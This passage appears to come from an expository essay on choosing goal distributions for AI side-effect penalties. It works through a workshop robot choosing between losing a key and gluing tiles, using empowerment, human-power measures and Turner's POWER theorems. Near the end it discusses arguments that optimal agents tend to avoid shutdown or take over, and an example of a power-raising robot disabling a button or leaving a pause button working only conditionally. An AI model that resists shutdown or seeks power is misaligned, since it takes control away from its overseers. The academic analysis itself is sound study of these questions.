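The robot takes route A and loses the key. Empowerment overcounts trivial goals for the same reason that equal weights on states do. When a route only removes states, the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is $1-2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the number of bits lost, so the two measures rank such routes alike. Bits do add up more sensibly, because each broken vase removes one bit however many the agent has already broken, whereas relative reachability barely counts the later ones. But gluing a single tile also removes one bit, as much as losing the key.

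A shorter horizon makes the problem worse. With one step, the bystander can reach 12 states at the baseline, 11 after route A and 2 after route B, so empowerment falls by 0.13 bits for the key and 2.6 bits for the floor.

The key counts for so little partly because the model leaves out the locks it opens. If the key opens $k$ independent locks, losing it removes $k+1$ bits of the bystander's empowerment, since the bystander can no longer change any of the locks, while the glue still removes 10. The robot therefore protects a key that opens at least ten locks.

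### Choosing what the person can sense and do

Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity from a person's actions to their own sensors, so effects that they can't perceive don't count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the choice of sensors as a matrix that selects which parts of the state an agent cares to control. With a sensor that registers only the key, empowerment in the workshop is 1 bit at the baseline, 0 after route A and 1 after route B, so the robot protects the key. With a sensor that registers only the floor, the robot gives up the key. Choosing the sensor therefore involves the same judgement as choosing the weights. Using whatever bystanders can perceive would avoid that judgement, but it wouldn't help with the tiles, because people can see a tile pattern without caring about it.

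Another objection is that empowerment depends on how the designer lists the actions, but duplicating or renaming actions does not change it. Splitting "turn the tile" into ninety-nine slightly different hand movements, for instance, does not give the bystander more control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example of 100 actions, all but one of which have the same effect. If the agent chose among them uniformly, the mutual information would be about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Channel capacity is 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the maximisation shifts probability onto the one action that differs.

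The reply does not cover how much a person can do in one step. If setting the whole floor to a chosen pattern counts as one action, the bystander's one-step empowerment is about 10 bits instead of 3.6. Over eleven steps, both descriptions give the same empowerment, because the bystander can reach every state either way. Most real rooms have no horizon at which this happens, since more time always brings more states within reach.

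### Skills and worst-case regret

One formal result seems to justify using information when goals are unknown. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that practise before anyone gives them a reward. The agent learns a set of skills, each of which is a policy $z$, and gives each a probability $p(z)$. Let $\rho(s\mid z)$ be the share of discounted time that skill $z$ spends in state $s$, and $\rho(s)$ the average over skills. The agent maximises

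$$I(s;z)=\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. This is a channel capacity with skills in place of action sequences. By a standard theorem of information theory, the average $\rho(s)$ that results is the one whose distance to the furthest policy is smallest.

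Suppose an adversary picks a reward function after the agent has chosen a starting distribution over states. The agent then shifts to a new distribution. Its loss is its shortfall from the best achievable reward (its regret) plus the divergence between the new distribution and the old. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the best starting point is the average state distribution of the skills, and that the worst-case loss then equals the maximum of $I(s;z)$. The agent can always avoid regret by moving all the way to the best policy's state distribution, so its loss need never exceed the divergence to that distribution. The adversary can make the reward so large that stopping short would increase the loss.

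For example, suppose an agent can settle in any of four rooms. It has one skill for each room, and on average it spends a quarter of its time in each. Whichever room the adversary rewards, the agent loses 2 bits. If it had started with 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others, the adversary would reward a neglected room and the agent would lose 3.3 bits. Equal weights therefore minimise the worst-case loss, and $p(z)$ is the least favourable distribution.

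The proof assumes that rewards depend only on states and that the agent adapts in one exact step, directly in the space of state distributions. Eysenbach and colleagues call such adaptation somewhat unrealistic, because a real agent would have to explore to learn how changing its policy alters the states it visits. Under a regularity condition, the method also learns at most as many skills as there are states, whereas the number of policies that are best for some reward can grow exponentially. In one of their three-state examples, it learns only two skills. A designer who used learned skills as the list of goals in a penalty would leave most goals out.

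The result also does not support a penalty on lost empowerment. If we ignore travel time, the worst-case total for a bystander falls from 11 bits in the untouched workshop to 1 bit after route B. Regret compares the bystander with the best they could do in the room as it now is, so the patterns that the glue rules out no longer count. The theorem concerns how to prepare for unknown rewards in a given environment, and preparing is easier when the environment offers fewer options.

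### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

Researchers have mostly used human empowerment as something for an assistant to increase. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this because goal inference can fail when the robot's model of a person is wrong. In their example, a robot works out that a person would have more control with two particular doors open, without guessing where the person is going. They added to the robot's reward a substitute for empowerment that is easier to compute, based on how varied the person's reachable final states are. They believed their method was the first to use empowerment successfully with real people. It did not outperform a robot that knew the person's goal.

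Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, scaled the idea up with learned representations. The robot's reward is the difference between two estimates of how well the present situation predicts a future state, one that includes the human's latest action and one that leaves it out. The robot therefore gets more reward when the human's actions make a difference to the future. Training alternates between improving the estimates and training the robot on the reward.

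These methods measure effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour rather than the maximum over all behaviour. The implied weights therefore depend on the person's habits. Someone who always walks straight to the cupboard has zero effective empowerment whether or not the key is there, because their actions never vary. A bystander who has not yet arrived has no recorded habits.

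Most of this work involves one person and one assistant. Yang and colleagues added a bystander, who shared a gridworld of walls and boxes with the user. The assistant learned to raise the user's effective empowerment by pushing or pulling boxes, or in some versions by moving any box on the grid. Each time a person reached their goal, they scored a point and a new goal appeared elsewhere. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment, summed over the episode, was lower than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

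The bystander's losses, reported earlier, depended strongly on the assistant's objective, even when the layout was identical, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for harm. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the reference assistant does. If those extra choices reduce the bystander's empowerment by 2 bits in total, and everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up worse off. The condition is close to simple arithmetic, but it ties the harm to the assistant's choices and not only to the layout of the room.

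Yang and colleagues argue that empowerment can detect harm that reachability misses. Suppose a workshop robot opens and closes the cupboard on its own schedule and ignores the visitor's attempts to use it. The cupboard is still open some of the time, so that state remains reachable, but the visitor's empowerment falls because their actions no longer determine whether it is open.

### When new options replace lost ones

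Empowerment is a single number, so gaining some reachable states can offset losing others. If the robot drops the key down the drain and also loosens an eleventh tile, the bystander can again reach 2,048 states, so their empowerment is still 11 bits and the penalty is zero. Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it would still penalize the loss of every state that requires the key.

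*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot that maximises a person's empowerment leaves them unable to reach any of their possible goals. The person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The robot can either offer a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person wants, or freeze the switches and make the goals reachable. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the goals reachable, the person can arrive at any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or not at all, which gives 13 histories and 3.7 bits, so the robot offers the board. The paper discloses that Claude, an AI model, drafted its text and derivations, but the counts are easy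 to check by hand.

Mutual information also stays the same if someone mixes up the controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that lets a person achieve either of two goals 90% of the time. If the interface is rewired to swap the goals, the person never gets what they want, but the mutual information between their goal and what happens is still 0.9 bits.

A defender of empowerment could reply that such cases are contrived and that control usually helps people get what they want. The same paper offers some support. In 1,000 random 50-state environments, states were ranked by empowerment and by a bound that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The simulation favoured agreement, however, because every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, whereas the workshop has 1,024 tile patterns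 that nobody wants.

### Counting attainable goals across people

The measure of power from Heitzig and Potham, introduced earlier, brings possible goals back in. If $C_h(g)$ is the discounted probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ when pursuing it, that person's power is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ must be above 1, which gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while a person who can attain each only half the time has −1 bit.

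The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, as in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). The model includes people's mistakes, which empowerment ignores. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is twenty times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With ζ at 2, their power is highest at 19 options, where they get what they want about 53% of the time. Going from 19 options to 100 lowers their power from 2.4 bits to 1.5 but raises their empowerment from 4.2 bits to 6.6. A robot that raises power would therefore stop adding options at 19.

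Heitzig and Potham combine people's power using the inequality-averse total described earlier, $-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$. With ξ at 2, reducing one person from one bit to zero outweighs any gain to up to three others who start with one bit each. They then use a similar formula to combine power across time and uncertain futures, so short periods of very low power weigh heavily.

This aversion to inequality can protect the workshop key. Suppose one visitor can turn the tiles and another can't bend down to reach them. We count each state as a goal and ignore how long anything takes.

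| | Power of visitor who can't reach the floor | Power of visitor who can | Total, ξ = 1 | Total, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 11 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Route A | 0 | 10 | −0.001 | 0.00 |
| Route B | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The robot takes route B if ξ is 1 or more. The margin is very small at 1 and a full bit at 2. Nobody had to specify that the key matters. But the result depends on the visitors' abilities, and if both could reach the floor, the robot would take route A at any ξ.

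The papers contain no tests with trained agents or people. In Heitzig and Potham's stylised examples, the robot does some welcome things, such as asking once for confirmation when a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. But a robot whose help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits would usually disable a button that destroys it, and would leave a pause button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the total as a constraint that forbids actions expected to lower it. This would be closer to a side-effect penalty, though they warn that sometimes no action may satisfy the constraint.

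Their measure treats all of a person's goals alike, so the result depends on how the designer divides up goals. Suppose the list contains "key available" and each of the 1,024 tile patterns. The visitor who can do everything loses 0.0014 bits of power on route A and 9 bits on route B. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion, noting that some goals have many more variations than others. They also propose making every state a goal, which avoids a separate list but gives the same losses as empowerment, 1 bit on route A and 10 bits on route B.

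They also suggest replacing the plain sum with an expected value under a prior over goals. The robot would update this prior as it learned about people. With the weights tried earlier on sets of states (0.9 for "key available" and the remaining 0.1 shared by the tile patterns), the same visitor loses 3.3 bits on route A and 0.15 bits on route B, so the robot protects the key.

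## Whether any distribution can be justified

The weights that protected the workshop key, such as 0.9 on "key available", reflect an opinion about what visitors want. A sceptic can argue that a designer without such an opinion has no good reason to choose any weights at all. The argument rests on four claims:

- The designer knows nothing about the bystander's goals.
- A designer who knows nothing should give every possibility the same weight. Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference.
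- The weights should not depend on how the designer describes the room, because a new description doesn't change what the bystander wants.
- Equal weights do depend on how the designer describes the room.

If all four claims are true, the designer has to both use equal weights and avoid them, so no distribution is acceptable. Anyone who thinks some distribution is acceptable has to reject at least one of the claims.

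### Equal weights under different descriptions

The workshop illustrates the last claim. Suppose that γ is 1, that each state is one goal, and that the glue on route B sets around the present tile pattern. (The workshop figures in this section are illustrations and do not come from the papers.)

| What a state records | States | Penalty, route A | Penalty, route B | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
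| The key | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| The tiles | 1,024 | 0 | 0.999 | A |
| The key and the tiles | 2,048 | 0.5 | 0.999 | A |
| The key, and whether the tiles show the present pattern | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

All four descriptions are accurate, and the designer weights the states equally each time.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of this problem in the late 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand gave three answers, each of which seems to treat all chords equally:

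- **1/3**, if the two ends of the chord are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle.
- **1/2**, if the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything from zero to the radius.
- **1/4**, if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that, in Bertrand's chord problem, the principle of indifference only requires the distribution of chords to stay the same when someone rotates the circle. It proves that the probability of a random chord being longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle can then be anything from 0 to 1. A chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre, and rotating the circle doesn't change a chord's distance from the centre, so the designer of the experiment can put any share of the probability inside that limit.

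Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He proved that the principle of indifference does not determine how to measure the size of a group of chords, so anyone who wants to treat equal-sized groups equally must first say what makes them equal in size. He therefore split Bertrand's question into an easy part, which specifies how someone physically produces the chord, and a hard part, which works out the probability from that. The debate continues in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), which replies to a 2024 book on the paradox by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel.

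### Letting the environment choose the description

One reply to the sceptic is that some descriptions are better than others. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question has the single answer 1/2. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is slightly larger or further to the left, and only one distribution meets that condition. Throwing straws at the floor from a distance would also produce this distribution.

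A designer could look for a similar condition in how the workshop behaves. Suppose two states count as one if the same actions are possible in both and lead to states that also count as one. Unlike the earlier merging rule, this one doesn't use anyone's rewards. All loose tile patterns merge, because anyone can turn any tile in each of them. Four kinds of state remain, with the key available or lost and the floor loose or glued. Route A rules out one of the four and route B rules out two, so the penalties are 0.25 and 0.5, and the robot gives up the key. If the designer decides that goals shouldn't depend on the glue, the states differ only in whether the key is available. The penalties are then 0.5 and 0, and the robot protects the key.

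The rule also depends on how the designer writes the model. If dropping a lost key or turning a glued tile counts as an action that does nothing, rather than an impossible one, then every state allows the same actions. All the states merge into one, and neither route has a penalty.

Merging removes trivial differences only if people can reverse them. Suppose the floor had ten dry leaves instead of tiles, which anyone could crush but nobody could restore. The rule would keep all 1,024 combinations of whole and crushed leaves apart, so a route that crushed every leaf would again have a penalty of 0.999, compared with 0.5 for losing the key. The rule would also merge a finished mosaic with a jumble of tiles, although a visitor might care a lot about the difference. The room's behavior shows what people can do there, but not how visitors form their goals, which is what the designer needs to know.

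### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also proposed a general rule for partial knowledge. The designer writes down what they know as constraints and picks the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them. This distribution assumes the least beyond the constraints. With no constraints and a finite list of goals, the rule gives equal weights, so the result again depends on how the designer describes the goals. Turner and colleagues call AUP's independent uniform rewards the maximum-entropy distribution, but that is true only if the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer assigns them state by state.

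The rule works better with a real constraint and a natural unit. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, for example, applied it to the time before a human reveals the goal, with the average time as the constraint. If the average is ten steps, there is a 65% chance that the human reveals the goal within ten steps. If the designer divides each step in half and repeats the calculation, the chance is 64%. How the designer divides time hardly matters because all the steps are equally long.

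Goals have no such unit. Suppose the designer knows that 60% of visitors need the key. If the goals are the 2,048 states, maximum entropy divides 0.6 equally among the states with the key and 0.4 equally among the others. The penalties are 0.6 for route A and 0.999 for route B, so the robot takes route A and gives up the key. If the goals are "key available" and each of the 1,024 tile patterns, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.4, so the robot takes route B and protects the key. The designer knows the same thing about visitors in both cases, but the list of goals determines the route.

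### Simplicity

Another suggestion is to give more weight to simpler goals. For example, "key available" has a shorter description than an exact pattern of ten tiles. In the standard version, a goal whose shortest description takes $L$ bits gets a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose a goal is a condition on some of the eleven things that can vary, such as "key available and tile 3 face up", and that each item in the condition takes five bits. With $q = 2^{-5}$, the two penalties are

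$$\text{A: } \frac{q}{1+2q} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 1-\Big(\frac{1+q}{1+2q}\Big)^{10}$$

or about 0.03 and 0.26. The robot gives up the key, because "tile 3 face up" is as simple as "key available" and there are ten tiles.

In a language with a two-bit name for the key and ten-bit names for the tiles, the penalties are 0.17 and 0.01, and the robot protects the key. Defenders of simplicity point out that the lengths of a goal's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This limit is useful for very long descriptions, but if the translator takes 100 bits, a goal's weight can change by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, far more than is needed to reverse the robot's choice.

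A designer could describe goals in ordinary English, which has a three-letter word for a key and no word for most tile patterns. This would probably work quite well, because people tend to have short words for things they often need. But English provides evidence about what people want, so the designer is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

### Partial knowledge

The designer knows something about other agents' possible goals, so the sceptic's weakest claim is that the designer knows nothing. If the robot will work in a building used by people, for example, the designer knows that people open cupboards, get hurt and need light. Even Turner and colleagues, whose theorems hold for any distribution, wrote that "we have prior information" about the goals that AI designers try to specify. Learning more from behaviour requires assumptions, since any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and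 biases, but the designer still has this prior knowledge.

Such knowledge is rarely precise enough to give a number. A designer may be sure that visitors want the key more often than they want a particular tile pattern, but have no reason to choose a weight of 0.7 over 0.8. One response is to reject the principle of indifference, keep every distribution that fits the evidence, and act only when they all lead to the same choice. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind in the 1980s, in which a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution in the set.

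The robot can avoid needless extra damage without any evidence about other agents' goals. If a third route both lost the key and glued the floor, its penalty would be at least as high as route A's and route B's under any goal distribution. The robot can't choose between A and B this way, because their ranking reverses between a distribution that puts all its weight on the key and one that puts it all on a tile pattern that the glue rules out.

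The statistician Peter Walley worked out in 1996 how such a set could shrink as evidence arrives. In a common version of his model, if $k$ of $n$ past visits were for the key, the probability that the next one will be lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+2}{n+2}$$

With no visits, the range runs from 0 to 1, which reasonably represents complete ignorance. It also doesn't depend on how the designer divides up the other goals, so it meets the sceptic's demand about descriptions. After three visits, all for the key, the range is 0.6 to 1. Every distribution in the set then gives the key more weight than all the tile patterns together, so the robot takes route B.

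A designer who starts with equal weights learns much more slowly. Suppose each of the 1,025 goals (the key and the 1,024 patterns) starts with one imaginary visit. The glue rules out 1,023 of the patterns, so the robot would protect the key only after 1,023 real visits in a row were for the key.

Walley's range still depends on the number 2, which sets how cautious the designer is. With 4 instead, the robot would need five visits for the key rather than three. The method also assumes that future visitors resemble past ones. If two of five visits were for the key, the range is 0.29 to 0.57, the distributions favor different actions, and the robot has to wait or ask. Waiting is not always safe. Despite these limits, the designer needs little evidence under this model in this case, provided "key available" is listed as a single goal.

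### What holds for most rearrangements of a goal distribution

A result by Turner and colleagues, in the 2021 paper that defined POWER, comes closest to a conclusion that holds for every goal distribution. It concerns what happens when someone reassigns the same rewards to different states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man, where the player can be caught by a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, surviving is best in four of the six possible orders and being caught is best in the other two.

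The general theorem compares two states, $s$ and $s'$. A possible future from a state records how much discounted time some policy spends in each state. Suppose that, after swapping the names of some pairs of states, the futures from $s$ include all the futures from $s'$. Then, for any distribution over bounded rewards and any discount factor, at least as many rearrangements of the distribution give $s$ more POWER than $s'$ as give $s'$ more POWER than $s$. The futures from $s$ need not include those from $s'$ that are never the single best choice for any reward.

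The conditions are demanding:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the state it is in, and it acts optimally.
- The match between the two sets of futures has to be exact, so irregular randomness can break it. If there is no discounting, only the places where the agent can settle have to match.
- To show that an action tends to be optimal, and not just that it leads to more POWER, the agent must be able to reach the states behind each action only by taking that action.

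Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement of optimal behaviour. Their version covers any way of making decisions that someone can redirect by rearranging its inputs, including some learning algorithms. It doesn't cover an agent that always takes the same action. They also showed that if the larger set of outcomes contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The rearranged inputs must also be among the inputs the theorem covers.

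This gives general support for keeping options open. The untouched workshop has 2,048 states where someone can settle, which include two copies of the set left after route A and 1,024 copies of the set left after route B. So under most rearrangements of any goal distribution, neither route increases what the bystander can achieve. Turner and colleagues reached the same conclusion about an agent in a room with a vase, because the agent would lose options by breaking the vase.

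The theorem favours route A, which loses the key, because it leaves 1,024 states and route B leaves two. This doesn't settle which route is better for the bystander, whose actual goal gives a reward of 1 to the 1,024 states with the key available and 0 to the rest. There are more than $10^{614}$ ways to rearrange this goal by choosing which 1,024 states get the 1. About three quarters of them make the routes equally good, and nearly all the others favour route A. Only the bystander's actual goal favours route B.

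Almost none of these rearranged goals are ones a person would hold. A typical one would reward having the key with some tile patterns and losing it with others, for no discernible reason. If the designer allows only plausible human goals, some of the rearranged goals are excluded and the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that "most" counts every rearrangement equally, although some may be more likely than others. Counting them equally applies the principle of indifference to rearrangements instead of states, so the result again depends on how the states are described. If the states record only the key, route B leaves two states and route A leaves one, and the theorem favours route B.

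Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, made a similar objection in a different debate. He was responding to a theorem that Turner and colleagues had used to argue that most rearrangements of an agent's rewards give it a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Thorstad imagined replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. These states play the same role as the workshop's tile patterns. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. Accepting that result would mean that designers could make agents harmless simply by adding Dreamland to their options. One could reply that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states alike because they are nearly the same, but then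 counting states is no longer a good guide to what the agent will do.

Thorstad also questioned what rearrangements show about anyone's actual goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, adding tiles to a floor doesn't make a visitor more likely to care about the tiles.

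Turner would probably reply that AI systems are different, since their goals come from a training process that designers don't fully control. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world. Even if that is true, the goals in a side-effect penalty belong mainly to people, and designers know far more about people's goals than about a random reward function.

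### Equal weights for practice tasks

An older result than the one on skills and worst-case regret also favours equal weights for an agent that knows nothing about its future goal. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) again studied agents that practise before anyone gives them a task, but asked how quickly they could then learn it. They considered a simple learner that explores with a fixed policy until it happens to end an episode at the goal, and then returns there every time.

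If the policy ends an episode in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$, the learner needs $1/\rho(s)$ episodes on average to find a goal at $s$. Goals take longest to find in the state where the policy ends least often, so a policy that ends in all states equally often minimises the worst-case average. Gupta and colleagues also showed that practising on goals drawn with equal probability produces this policy.

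Equal exploration is no longer best when the designer knows the goal distribution $p$. The learner should then visit each state in proportion to $\sqrt{p(s)}$. Suppose there are two possible goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Visiting them equally often, or in proportion to their probabilities, takes two episodes on average to reach the actual goal. Visiting them in a ratio of three to one takes 1.6 episodes.

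The proof assumes that nothing in the environment is random, that the only reward comes at the end of an episode, and that the learner remembers nothing from failed attempts. Gupta and colleagues noted that rewards along the way could make other kinds of exploration better. They extended the result from goal states to whole courses of action, but for ordinary rewards the extension gives only a loose bound.

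Their experiments used simulated tasks such as steering a four-legged robot to a target. Agents that had practised on automatically generated tasks learned faster than agents that started from scratch. On the four-legged robot, agents that had practised on hand-designed tasks did better still, but when those tasks didn't match the real ones, agents often did worse than with the automatic tasks. This is some evidence that a general distribution can be safer than a specific one that is wrong.

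The result doesn't carry over to the workshop robot, which can lose the key only once. Gupta and colleagues' learner can try any number of times and loses only time when it makes a mistake. Their proof also uses equal weights for states, so the designer still has to decide what counts as a state.

### What a designer can defend

A designer can defend a goal distribution as a set of assumptions that other people can check, but not as neutral. For the workshop, the assumptions might be that any visitor who needs the key doesn't care what the tiles show, that every goal is worth the same, that visitors can do whatever the robot can, and that at least half of them come for the key. Someone who uses the workshop could point out which of these is wrong.

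The designer can then test how much the robot's choice depends on them.

| Goal distribution | Penalty, route A | Penalty, route B | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on 2,048 states | 0.5 | 0.999 | A |
| Independent random rewards | 0.0005 | 0.33 | A |
| Simplicity, five bits per item | 0.03 | 0.26 | A |
| Maximum entropy, 60% need the key, goals are states | 0.6 | 0.999 | A |
| Maximum entropy, 60% need the key, goals are sets | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |
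| Walley's range after three visits for the key | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | B |

Counting the rows that favour each route would be a mistake, since it would give equal weight to whichever distributions the designer happened to try. The table is useful for finding the source of the disagreement. The robot protects the key only in the rows that treat "key available" as a single goal, so the designer should find out whether visitors think of it that way. Tests on goals the agent has not seen can also help, but only if they include cases where protecting one thing means damaging another.

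A designer can also report the point at which the choice changes, which is often easier to defend than an exact weight. In the workshop, the choice changes when the weight on "key available" crosses about one half, as found earlier. If the key opens a first-aid cupboard and the designer rates it ten times as important as a tile pattern, this threshold falls to one eleventh. The designer then only has to argue that more than about one visitor in eleven will need the cupboard.

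The people affected can correct the remaining mistakes, but only before the robot crosses. In the game where the human reveals the goal later, the agent prepares by staying flexible, but here both routes destroy something permanently. The designer could post a notice a week in advance that the robot will cross by route B and that the tiles will be stuck afterwards. Somebody who was planning a mosaic could then object, and the designer could move the tiles or change the route. The notice would not reach future visitors who have never been to the building, so the designer should also ask people who use similar workshops, and should not take silence to mean that nobody minds.
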